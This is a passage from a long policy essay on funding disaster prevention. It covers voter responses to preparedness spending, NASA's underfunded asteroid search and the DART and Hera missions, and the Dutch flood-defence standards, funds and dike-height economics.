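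Both sides cite California's Proposition 1E of 2006, a ballot measure that raised $4.1 billion for flood defences and won 64% of the vote. Gilens and colleagues point out that a poll two weeks earlier had predicted 60%, so people voted much as they said they would. Healy and Malhotra stress that experts had warned about the levees well before Katrina, but that large-scale action came only after it. The two readings are compatible if voters will pay for prevention when offered a clear proposal, but such proposals are rarely made without a disaster.

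The same distinction probably explains most of the conflict between the surveys and the election returns. Respondents learn from the questionnaire what a governor did, but voters may never hear about a mitigation grant. Politicians may also misread voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Yet legislators typically think people care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee, so voters do not hear of it and cannot reward it.

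There is less evidence from outside the United States. Bechtel and Hainmueller found that a German government won large and lasting electoral gains by providing timely flood relief, but they did not measure spending on prevention. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments do prepare for natural hazards when their leaders have a motive and the state is capable of doing so. Neither study repeats Healy and Malhotra's comparison in another country, so voters' failure to reward preparedness may be peculiar to American presidential elections.

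Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports recent cuts in US federal funding for both disaster relief and prevention. If politicians followed the incentives that Healy and Malhotra describe, they would have protected relief, because voters reward it.

### Visibility, audits and fixed budgets

If voters do not notice prevention, politicians should make it easier to see. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency tried this with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the president's party in counties with these communities than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since they could not rule out that other differences between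 the counties explained it. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage.

The finding that large projects win no more votes than small ones suggests that making a project larger does little to make up for a lack of local involvement. Relying on visibility to win votes also favours measures that people can easily see, such as airport security, over better maps or stronger pipes. It doesn't resolve doubts about politicians' motives either, since a dishonest mayor can hold the same opening ceremony for a levee as an honest one.

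Suspicious voters need an auditor whom the politician did not choose, who reports before the election and catches most abuses. A published list of projects and prices would make the auditor's job easier. Andrews recommends committing funds to specific uses in advance. She says an Oklahoma mayor was able to embezzle $4 million of prevention money because nobody had decided how to spend it.

Fixing yearly spending by law, as the Dutch do with ring-fenced money for flood defences, would deal with both problems. Voters could not infer a politician's motives from the spending, and the politician would not need them to notice it. Officials could still choose the wrong contractor or river, so a fixed budget also needs an auditor, and elected representatives should be able to revise it at set intervals. Such a law is easiest to pass soon after a disaster. It would have to guarantee the yearly payments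 until the work is finished, because the levees planned for New Orleans were still incomplete after forty years.

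## The search for dangerous asteroids

In 2005 the United States Congress gave NASA the goal of finding 90% of the larger near-Earth asteroids by 2020. Congress set aside no money for the work, and NASA missed the deadline. By 2023 NASA was spending about forty times as much on protection from asteroids as in 2008, although the danger was the same.

### Why astronomers can foresee an impact

Gravity controls almost all of an asteroid's motion, so astronomers who have measured its position on enough nights can calculate where it will be decades later. They can often tell whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, and on what day, which is more specific than geologists' estimates of how often large eruptions happen.

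*NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure for assessing whether an asteroid could hit Earth. Observatories around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which calculates an initial orbit. A centre at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then calculates a more precise orbit and checks it for possible impacts over the next century. Forecasts much further ahead are less reliable because small errors grow with time and a close pass by a planet magnifies them.

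All this works only for asteroids that someone has found. In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded without warning above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. In June 2020 an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres across passed closer to the Earth than the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. An impact could have levelled buildings more than 20 km away.

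Searching therefore reduces the risk of a surprise even if nobody ever deflects an asteroid. NASA estimates that by April 2025 it had found about 45% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. If none of those will hit this century, and the undiscovered ones are as likely to hit as the known ones seemed before they were found, 55% of the original risk remains. Finding 90% would cut that to 10%, a reduction of more than four-fifths.

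### What a small push can do

Suppose engineers change an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, ten years before it would hit the Earth. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so the asteroid ends up about 3,160 km from where it would have been. The Earth's radius is 6,370 km, so an asteroid heading for the planet's centre would still hit.

This calculation leaves out the push's effect on the asteroid's orbit, which makes deflection easier. A push along the direction of travel changes the size of the orbit, and so the time the asteroid takes to go round the Sun. For a nearly circular orbit, a small percentage change in speed changes the period by about three times that percentage. The asteroid gets further behind or ahead of schedule on every circuit, and after time *t* it has shifted along its path by about 3 × Δ*v* × *t*, where Δ*v* is the change in speed. A change of 1 cm per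 second shifts it about 9,500 km in ten years.

Even so, the miss would be narrow at best. The Earth's gravity bends the paths of passing objects inwards, so an asteroid approaching at 15 km per second hits if its original path would have taken it within about 8,000 km of the Earth's centre. Part of the shift may also do nothing to widen the miss, depending on the angle at which the two orbits cross. And the calculation assumes that the push can be delivered, although a large asteroid is very hard to move.

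### DART and Hera

NASA tested whether it could change an asteroid's orbit on 26 September 2022, when it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatens the Earth. The spacecraft weighed 580 kg and struck at 6.1 km per second, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). Before the collision, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to circle Didymos. The collision shortened this by about 33 minutes, much more than models had predicted.

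The change in the period shows roughly how hard the push was. A drop of 33 minutes is 4.6%, which by the same rule of three means a change in speed of about 1.5%. Dimorphos was moving around Didymos at roughly 15 centimetres per second, so its speed changed by 2 to 3 millimetres per second. If Dimorphos has the density of ordinary loose rock, the spacecraft's momentum alone would have changed its speed by only about 0.8 millimetres per second. The rest of the push came from rock and dust blasted off the surface (Greenwood, 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*).

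If one DART spacecraft changed the speed of an asteroid like Dimorphos by 2.5 millimetres per second, it would have to strike about 27 years before the predicted collision with Earth to shift the asteroid by one Earth radius. With ten years' warning, the same shift would take three such spacecraft, or nine if the asteroid threw off no debris. An asteroid one kilometre across would be about 290 times as heavy, so the same impact would barely move it. NASA has also studied nuclear explosions and spacecraft that would slowly tow or push an asteroid, but has tried none of them.

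Telescopes on Earth could time the orbit of Dimorphos but could not show what DART's impact had done to the asteroid itself. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft arrived in November 2026 to examine it. Scientists had debated whether the impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or made no visible difference. "The answer turns out to be all three at once," said Patrick Michel, who leads Hera's science team, in a statement published by YubaNet as *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). A crater the size of a sports stadium has flattened the face that DART struck, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022.

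Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards the Earth, but it now tumbles chaotically. Hera also found hundreds of boulders, the largest a few metres across, moving around the two asteroids. Most objects smaller than 10 metres break up in the atmosphere, so debris of this size would be far less dangerous than the asteroid itself.

The size of the crater suggests that Dimorphos is weak and loosely held together, which may be why it threw off so much rock. The same collision might give a more solid asteroid a much smaller push, but one test cannot show how much smaller. Hera should reduce this uncertainty. It will move closer in December 2026, and in January 2027 it is due to release two small satellites to study the interior of Dimorphos and the surrounding dust. Until engineers know more, they would be wise to assume that debris will add little to the push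 and to plan on sending more than one spacecraft.

### How a warning rises and falls

Defenders would also have to decide when to take a warning seriously, and asteroid 2024 YR4 shows why this is difficult. Soon after a NASA-funded telescope discovered it, JPL's monitoring system calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability passed 1% in January 2025 and reached about 3% in February. Later that month, further observations showed that the chance of an impact in the next century was negligible.

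An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth can rise before it drops to zero, even if the early estimates were sound. Suppose early observations leave an asteroid equally likely to pass anywhere along a line 1.27 million km long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide and covers 1% of the line, so the chance of an impact is 1%. More observations shorten the line to 420,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3%, although the asteroid's course has not changed. If further observations shorten the line to 200,000 km and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

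The estimated chance of an impact often rises before a near miss, because the Earth stays within the asteroid's range of possible paths until late in the process. Each estimate already takes account of everything astronomers have learned, so a rise from 1% to 3% is no reason to expect a further rise. If the estimates are accurate, at most a third of warnings that start at 1% will reach 3%, and one in a hundred will end in an impact.

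NASA had to raise the alarm because, since at least 2017, its rules have required it to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies whenever an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It also had to tell the United Nations, because NASA coordinates the international warning network. But the rule obliges officials only to pass on a warning. It does not impose a duty to act on one, which Japan also lacked before Fukushima.

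### A mandate without money

In 1998, NASA began a sustained search for objects at least one kilometre across, which could do damage worldwide. It spent only $3 million to $5 million a year on the search, and by 2011 it estimated that it had found more than 90% of these objects.

The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 extended the search to objects of 140 metres or more and made warning of impacts one of NASA's official purposes. Smaller asteroids are far more numerous and much harder to find. An object 140 metres wide reflects about a fiftieth as much light as an equally dark one a kilometre wide. NASA nevertheless continued to spend less than $4 million on the search in most years, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

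NASA had found 24% of these objects by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, a gain of about two percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 90% around 2047. Without better instruments it would probably take longer, because astronomers usually find the brightest and most accessible asteroids first.

### Where the money came from

Casey Dreier, head of space policy at the American advocacy group The Planetary Society, tried to explain why the money eventually came by comparing NASA's budgets with the events around them (*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, 2019). Spending on planetary defence, which covers both the search for asteroids and ways to deflect them, rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023. The table shows the main steps up to 2019.

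| Budget year | NASA's request | Amount received | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | The 2005 law was already in force |
| 2011 | $20.8 million | $7.8 million | The White House planned to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | The same plan |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million | NASA proposed moving a small asteroid near the Moon for astronauts to visit |
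| 2018 | $50 million | $76 million | Congress was paying for early work on DART |
| 2019 | $150 million | $157 million | NASA formally adopted DART |

New policy usually followed alarming events. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, and the House of Representatives called for a search for kilometre-sized objects. Astronomers discovered the asteroid Apophis in 2004, and for a time thought it might hit the Earth. The Survey Act followed a year later.

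The search received funding when it was useful for something else. In its budget requests for 2011 and 2014, NASA argued that astronauts could not visit an asteroid until astronomers had found a suitable one. Congress began to pay for DART in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks the likely reason is that the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland needed work, because it was finishing a large spacecraft and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow it.

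### Does the explanation fit the record?

The timing supports Dreier's main point. The 2005 law brought no increase in funding for five years, and the Chelyabinsk explosion came too late to explain the increase proposed for 2014, because the White House had already settled that request. Public support for prevention, which surveys also find for other disasters, does not explain the budget either. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Space Review, six in ten Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon. Yet in 2024 NASA allotted $297 million to planetary defence and $7.6 billion to its exploration programme, which is mainly about sending people to the Moon and Mars.

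It is hard to rule out other causes for the first increase. Early in 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a report on what a larger search could achieve. NASA's budget request for 2011 cited both that report and the plans for astronauts, so it is unclear which mattered more.

NASA kept funding the search after it dropped the plan to move an asteroid in 2017, which suggests that the money did not depend entirely on the astronaut program. Spending on the search fell to $35 million in 2018 but recovered to $59 million the next year. In 2025 it was $41 million, nearly the same as in 2014, although inflation had reduced its value by about a quarter. An established interest seems to have mattered more for starting the spending than for keeping it going.

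The largest project, NEO Surveyor, fits Dreier's explanation least well. It is a space telescope designed to find the asteroids covered by the 2005 law. For years it lost competitions to purely scientific missions, as the explanation would predict, but then Congress pressed for it harder than NASA did. A 2022 law required NASA to give the telescope priority. For 2023, NASA requested only $39.9 million for it, and Congress told the agency to spend at least $90 million, according to *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a paper by the Alliance for Space Development, which campaigns for the telescope.

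This is hard to reconcile with Dreier's view that growth came mainly from NASA's own requests. It also suggests that the 2005 law was more useful than it seemed in its first five years. Because the law named a size, a percentage and a date, anyone could see that NASA was falling short. In 2020 the Inspector General cited the target in recommending that NASA ask for the money to meet it, and NASA agreed. Japan's 2006 guide for nuclear plants set no such measure, so outsiders had much less to judge by.

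The telescope also provides work for laboratories and contractors in several states, which may have helped it in Congress. The whole test rests on one agency and a few large budget increases, so it supports only the limited conclusion that prevention gets money more easily when it serves an established interest, as work on large volcanic eruptions rarely has. It does not show that prevention can never get money in other ways.

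### One full-time official

The NASA Office of Inspector General found in 2025 that the programme had outgrown its staff. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, after an earlier audit criticised it for leaving one manager in charge of a loose collection of projects. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and part-time staff. NASA's strategy contained 42 tasks for planetary defence, and some of the other departments involved did not know they were responsible for any.

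Two internal reviews had described the shortage of staff in 2023. NASA never released one because its authors expected senior managers to object, and officials told the auditors that neither review had led to changes. The office belongs to a part of NASA that exists mainly to make discoveries, so its projects compete for money with missions to Mars. The auditors concluded that this had put planetary defence at a disadvantage for years, though they thought its standing was improving.

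The same competition made NEO Surveyor more expensive. In 2021 NASA expected it to cost at most $991 million over its whole life and to launch in 2026. By November 2022 the estimate was $1.6 billion, with a launch by June 2028. The project had planned on $174.2 million for 2023 but received $84 million less, even though Congress more than doubled NASA's request. Managers postponed work on the spacecraft and had to renegotiate contracts, which added $136 million to the cost, more than the shortfall itself.

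### What NEO Surveyor should find

The telescope will detect infrared light, which asteroids give off because the Sun warms them. Ground-based telescopes mostly detect reflected sunlight, so they miss asteroids that are as dark as charcoal and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. They also measure size poorly, and a defender would need to know how big an approaching asteroid was. An asteroid that reflects 4% of sunlight can look as bright as one that reflects 25%, even though the darker one is two and a half times as wide and, if both are made of the same rock, about sixteen times as heavy.

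Engineers were assembling and testing the telescope in May 2026, with launch set for no earlier than September 2027, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026). A September launch would be several months ahead of NASA's commitment. The mission must find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and it aims to find 90% within 10 to 12. Even if everything goes well, NASA will meet the target set in 2005 nearly two decades late.

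Congress has so far protected funding for the NEO Surveyor telescope. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget to $3.9 billion but still requested $266.3 million for the telescope. Congress approved $7.25 billion for science and $300 million for the telescope, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The 2027 budget is not settled. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026, and in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), The Planetary Society expects the Congress that meets in January to make the final decision.

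Funding may fall more sharply after the launch. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) projected $346.3 million for planetary defence in 2027 and $81 million in 2028. Much of this drop is to be expected, since a telescope costs less to run than to build. But the projected budget would not fund another space mission, such as a second deflection test or a spacecraft to quickly inspect a threatening asteroid.

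The telescope will also create work on the ground, because astronomers must observe each new asteroid repeatedly to determine its orbit. Two observatories told the auditors that they had put off maintenance, and one needed to replace two old cameras.

The asteroid Apophis, which is about 335 metres wide, will pass within 32,000 km of the Earth in April 2029. Astronomers have ruled out an impact, and the flyby will give them a rare chance to see how a large asteroid responds to the Earth's gravity. NASA has a spacecraft on the way to study it, but the White House proposed ending that mission in its budgets for both 2026 and 2027.

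## Flood protection in the Netherlands

Dutch law sets standards for flood defences and reserves money for building them, whereas Congress gave NASA a deadline for finding asteroids but not the money to meet it. The Netherlands has more reason than most countries to require and fund flood defences, since 55% of its land, home to two-thirds of its people, can flood.

The Dutch flood protection system grew out of the North Sea storm of 1 February 1953, which broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) put the damage at 1.5 to 2 billion guilders, about a tenth of a year's national income according to *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam and colleagues, 2014).

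Dutch engineers had long built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record at each place. In 1939 one of them, P. J. Wemelsfelder, plotted fifty years of high tides at the Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. Higher tides were steadily rarer, but the plot showed no sign of a maximum. A government committee appointed in 1940 reached the same conclusion, which meant that a flood higher than any on record would come sooner or later. Yet before 1953 nobody designed dikes to a specified level of safety, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*. The German occupation and the rebuilding afterwards probably explain much of the delay, although the country had almost eight years of peace before the 1953 flood.

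### How high to build a dike

After the flood, the government set up a Delta Committee, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. No dike can keep out every possible flood, so he looked for the height at which raising a dike further would cost more than it saved.

He began with Wemelsfelder's finding that the chance of a flood falls exponentially with height. If *p*₀ is the yearly chance that the sea rises above the present dikes, raising them by *x* metres reduces it to *p*₀e⁻ᵅˣ, where *α* measures how quickly very high tides become rarer with height. Raising the dikes costs a fixed sum *I*₀ for starting work plus *k* for every metre.

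Van Dantzig assumed that any flood above the dike would destroy everything behind it, worth *V*. The expected loss is then *p*₀*V*e⁻ᵅˣ a year. Dividing this by the discount rate *r* gives the present value of all future losses, so the total cost is

*I*₀ + *kx* + *p*₀*V*e⁻ᵅˣ/*r*

This total is lowest where one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

*x* = (1/*α*) ln(*αp*₀*V*/*rk*)

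The table gives the figures van Dantzig used when he wanted to be cautious.

| Symbol | Meaning | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | Yearly chance of a flood above the present dikes, at 4.25 m | 0.0038, or 1 in 263 |
| *α* | Rate at which the chance falls with each metre | 2.6, which halves it every 27 cm |
| *V* | Value of everything a flood would destroy | 10 billion guilders |
| *k* | Cost of each extra metre | 42 million guilders |
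| *r* | Interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth | 2% a year |

With these numbers, *x* is about 1.8 metres, so the dikes should rise from 4.25 to about 6.1 metres. This cuts the yearly chance of a flood to about 1 in 31,000. The first extra metre costs 42 million guilders and reduces expected losses by about 1,760 million. The second costs the same and reduces them by 131 million, and a third would reduce them by only 10 million.

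Van Dantzig's fuller version also allowed for dikes sinking relative to the sea, and doubled *V* to cover deaths and other losses without a market price. Using the worst-case value for every uncertain figure, he got a dike height of 6.73 metres. He thought this too pessimistic and concluded that roughly 6 metres would be safe enough.

He acknowledged weaknesses in his analysis. Reliable tide records went back only to 1888, so he was estimating floods far rarer than any in the data, and the highest recorded floods were more frequent than his formula predicted. His central estimate for the Hook of Holland puts the chance of a 6-metre flood at about 1 in 200,000 a year, but his cautious figures put it at 1 in 25,000. He also found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment. This problem becomes much worse over the centuries considered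 in the Yellowstone proposal.

Deaths were the most awkward part of the calculation. Van Dantzig calculated that doubling the material losses of 1953 to account for deaths would value each life at about 100,000 guilders, far more than he thought anyone would accept as a general rule. His own figures give nearly a million. He saw no scientific way to choose the multiplier, so he left it to the government. Even doubling *V* adds only 27 cm to the dike, because the chance of a flood falls so quickly with height.

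He also warned that losses might not grow in proportion to the flooded area. Beyond some point the rest of the country would be too poor to recover the land, and the loss would jump. He could not estimate the chance or the cost of this, and left it out of the formula.

### From a formula to a legal duty

In 1958 the Delta Act put standards for the coast into law. Parliament set a yearly probability of flooding and left engineers to work out how high the dikes had to be. The standards later covered all 53 large areas enclosed by dikes or high ground, and ranged from 1 in 10,000 for the most important parts of the coast to 1 in 1,250 along the upper rivers. Someone who lives for eighty years behind a dike that just meets the standard has a 0.8% chance of seeing a flood in those parts of the coast and a 6% chance along the upper rivers.

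Van Dantzig's central estimate is that the sea at the Hook of Holland exceeds 4.28 metres once in 1,000 years on average, and 5.03 metres once in 10,000. Making the coast ten times safer therefore takes only another 75 cm of dike height, which helps to explain how the Dutch could afford standards that would look extravagant in other countries.

A safety standard expressed as a probability also stays meaningful when conditions change. The law requires periodic tests, and the authorities must strengthen any dike that fails one. A dike can fail a test because it has sunk or decayed, because the climate has changed, or because scientists have learned more about floods. A new estimate of the danger therefore leads to building work, a link that Japan lacked before Fukushima.

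The duty has not always led to repairs in time. In 1995 the Rhine and Meuse rose to the tops of their dikes, and the authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people. No dike broke, but in some places the river defences did not meet the legal standard. The government started an urgent repair programme and later a project called Room for the River, at an estimated cost of €2.2 billion.

A dike built only to the legal minimum would soon fall below it, and large projects take 15 to 25 years from decision to completion. Eijgenraam and colleagues therefore treat the standard as the point at which to start work. For Voorne-Putten, an area south-west of Rotterdam, they recommended a standard of 1 in 10,000 but a new dike designed for 1 in 20,000. The extra protection gives the authorities time to rebuild before the risk becomes too high.

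### Correcting van Dantzig

In van Dantzig's simple formula, the chance of a flood multiplied by *V* equals *rk*/*α* at the best dike height, or about 320,000 guilders a year in the example. Because *rk*/*α* doesn't depend on *V*, the chance of a flood should fall to a fifth if the property behind the dike becomes five times as valuable. That requires raising the dike by another 62 cm.

Van Dantzig allowed for growing wealth when he chose the initial dike height, but his plan then raised the dikes only enough to offset sinking, so the chance of a flood stayed the same while the possible damage grew. Carel Eijgenraam, an economist at the government's policy bureau, noticed the mistake. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), he showed that under some conditions the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a constant range. Eijgenraam and Morks had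 already concluded in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006) that the legal standards rested on an incomplete and incorrect method.

By 2008 the flood protection standards were out of date, because the economy had grown fivefold since 1953 and the population had almost doubled. That year a second Delta Committee recommended making every area at least ten times safer, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion.

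Eijgenraam's team tested that advice with a model that chose when, where and by how much to raise the dikes over at least 300 years. Researchers estimated the cost of twenty possible heightenings for each of 652 dike sections. They also surveyed residents to estimate the value of a statistical life, the amount an analysis assigns to preventing one death. The estimate was about €6 million for floods, compared with €2.5 million for road accidents. People apparently dislike flood risk more because they cannot control it and hold the government responsible.

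According to the model, standards should be raised in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, the south of Flevoland and some areas near Rotterdam. Many of the standards that were weakest relative to the danger were along the rivers, because floods there would be deeper than on the coast, even though the land is higher. The improvements would cost €3.7 billion, which is €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. They would reduce expected damage by about €200 million a year at first and €400 million a year by 2050. The excluded investments would have returned only 1% on average in their first year.

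The €7.8 billion is the difference in cost between two plans, not money the government had already set aside. Some of that spending is postponed rather than avoided, because the team advised delaying the other improvements until they became worthwhile. Still, the research contracts cost only about €4 million, and other organisations spent several million more, so even a small fraction of the saving would have repaid the research many times over.

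The results for individual areas were uncertain. For a recommended flood probability of 1 in 2,000 a year, the 80% confidence interval could run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of areas was more reliable, and so was the finding that protection standards did not need to rise tenfold everywhere. In 2012 the chairman of the second Delta Committee accepted the new conclusions.

### A minimum for every resident

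Under cost-benefit analysis, places with more valuable property get stricter flood standards. In the earlier example, a polder (an area of low land enclosed by dikes) with property worth a hundredth as much but an equally expensive dike would get a standard of about 1 in 310 per year. If a flood there killed 1% of the residents, each resident's chance of dying in a flood would be about 1 in 31,000 per year.

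The standards in force since 2017 prevent this by adding a limit on individual risk. Nobody living behind the main dikes should have a yearly chance of dying in a flood greater than 1 in 100,000. The polder in the example would therefore need a standard of at least 1 in 1,000, whatever its property is worth. Where cost-benefit analysis gives a stricter standard, as it usually does for a city, that standard applies. The law also sets the standard for each stretch of dike separately, since a breach can do far more damage in some places than in others.

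The minimum requires some work that cost-benefit analysis alone would reject, so the final saving must differ from €7.8 billion. But it gives people in thinly populated areas a reason to support the system, and it makes the standard easy to explain to people unfamiliar with discount rates.

### Who keeps the work going

Regional water boards, the oldest of which date from the thirteenth century, maintain most of the dikes. Residents elect most of the boards' members, and the boards levy their own taxes, so spending on dikes does not compete with spending on schools. The boards and the state share the cost of strengthening the main dikes under a fixed formula that spreads the expense across the whole country.

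At the national level, a second Delta Act, in force since 2012, gave a legal basis to three connected institutions, the Delta Commissioner, the Delta Programme and the Delta Fund. The commissioner, an official independent of the ministries, proposes the programme every year. The cabinet must send the proposal to parliament, with its reply, on the day it presents the national budget. The fund pays for the state's share of the work, and by law its money can be spent only on water management.

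The commissioner cannot order anyone to build a dike. The post has influence because ministers must respond publicly each year to the commissioner's advice, which they might prefer to ignore. The British government had no such obligation when its scientific advisers criticised its use of the risk register.

The latest programme, *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026), plans over several periods at once.

| Period | Task |
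|---|---|
| Every year | The commissioner's proposal, the cabinet's reply and the fund's budget |
| Every six years | A review of the long-term course |
| By 2050 | Basic protection for everyone behind the dikes |
| 2050 to 2100 | Replacing the storm surge barriers as they reach the end of their lives |

The fund has about €2.1 billion in both 2026 and 2027. Total Dutch spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation is just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of national income, according to *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The current commissioner, Co Verdaas, wants to raise this to at least 2%.

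### How much protection a ring-fenced fund gives

A ring-fenced fund is money that the law reserves for one purpose and keeps out of yearly bargaining with other departments. When the Dutch government wanted to use its fund for a new climate-adaptation scheme in 2020, it first had to amend the Water Act, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2025). The law also required an evaluation within five years. These rules protect the fund's purpose well, because a minister who wants to spend the money on something else must do so openly.

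The amount of money in the fund is less secure, because Parliament still passes a budget for it every year, most recently in the *Wet van 8 april 2026 tot vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat*. The government has also withheld the fund's inflation adjustment, which reduces what the fund can buy but doesn't break the ring-fence. Planners normally schedule more work than they can pay for, because some projects always run late. In 2025 the dike programme kept closer to schedule than usual and the fund overspent, so the government had to bring €225 million forward from 2027.

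Governments can also revise spending planned for later years. In October 2026 the member of parliament Kostić questioned the minister, Karremans, about plans to withdraw money from a programme for the country's large waters, starting in 2033. Kostić objected that €567 million would go to repairing concrete infrastructure (Karremans, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*). The repairs may well be more urgent, but the case shows how easily a government can change spending that is seven years away.

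Reserving money does not guarantee that work will be done on time either. The national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) that nearly three-quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 had run late, which made them more expensive. Those measures were meant to prevent water shortages, so their delays are weak evidence about dikes. But dike strengthening on the island of Schiermonnikoog has also paused while the authorities argue about which standard should apply, according to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

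A fund combined with a legal standard is safer than either alone. If a government cuts the fund, more dikes fail their tests, and anyone can see that the country is breaking its own law. NASA's asteroid target helped its supporters in the same way, but the Dutch also have boards that levy taxes and whose main job is to meet the standard.

### Planning for a sea level nobody can predict

Sea-level rise sharply reduces the protection a dike provides. With van Dantzig's *α* of 2.6, a rise of one metre makes a flood about thirteen times as likely, so a dike built for a yearly flood risk of 1 in 10,000 would face a risk of about 1 in 740. How soon the sea rises by a metre depends on future emissions and how fast the ice sheets melt, and estimates for the period after 2100 differ enormously.

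This uncertainty matters little for the legal standards. Eijgenraam and colleagues found that the best standard does not depend on the climate scenario, because faster sea-level rise mainly affects when a dike needs raising, rather than how safe it should be. Planners must still decide when to build, and they could waste billions on a barrier designed for the wrong sea level.

Dutch planners deal with uncertainty about sea-level rise through adaptation pathways. They map out a series of measures, estimate the conditions under which each would stop being adequate, and work out which measures could follow it. They watch for signs that the next decision is due. Suppose a barrier can cope with one metre of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work must start once it has risen by 75 cm. At 2 cm a year, work must start at 50 cm. Planners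 do not need to know today how fast the sea will rise, but they must measure both its level and its rate of rise.

Some cheap steps have to come early to keep later choices open. The 2027 programme calls for reserving land along all the large rivers and lakes for future dikes, and for keeping sand available to build up the coast. Reserving land is unpopular in a crowded country where it is also wanted for housing. The six-yearly review, described in *Herijking Deltaprogramma* (2025), prepares for choices that are not yet necessary, including the response to extreme sea-level rise.

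A flexible plan also gives politicians an excuse to wait, so someone has to say when it is time to act. In July 2025, in a letter published with *Deltaprogramma 2026*, Verdaas wrote that the existing Delta Works would last for decades and that there was still some time to prepare for new ones. By September 2026 the review had found that the climate was changing faster than expected. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) said that preparations for new works, including a replacement for the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, must start now and that continuing on the present course was "no option".

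Flood protection is also becoming more expensive. New pumps at IJmuiden, which would move river water out to a higher sea, may cost around €2 billion, according to Gore-Langton. The cabinet agreed in 2025 to study long-term funding for such work, but it has not committed itself to Verdaas's 2%. The coming decisions will test the system more than the 2017 reforms did, because those reforms required less money than the government's own advisers had recommended.

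### What other countries could copy

The Dutch had water boards and concentrated flood risk long before 1953, and good statistical warnings from 1939, but their dikes still failed in the 1953 flood. Old institutions and an obvious danger were therefore not enough. After the flood, the Dutch added a measurable standard and a national commitment to pay for it.

A major flood is not enough to ensure lasting protection either. New Orleans flooded in 1965, and its levees were still unfinished forty years later. The Dutch improved their system without a second catastrophe. They adopted the 2017 standards 64 years after their last major flood, with support from successive coalitions and a unanimous motion in parliament. The near-flood of 1995 helped, but most countries have near misses that they could use to build support for prevention.

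The Dutch approach is harder to copy where few people are at risk of flooding. Two-thirds of Dutch voters live in areas that can flood, so a majority pays mainly for its own protection. In a country where only a twentieth of the population is at risk, national politicians have much less to gain from funding flood defences. A local levy would suit such a country better, because only the people it protects would have to agree to it. But poor districts could not afford good defences on their own, so the levy would still need something like the Dutch formula for sharing costs. Finland uses another kind of dedicated fund for nuclear waste, paid for by the companies that produce the waste.

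Other countries could easily adopt the standard itself. Eijgenraam's team has advised on standards in China and France, and the team's model needs only local data on floods, property and building costs. The best-known American standard allows a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, which gives someone who lives for eighty years behind a levee built to that standard a 55% chance of a flood.

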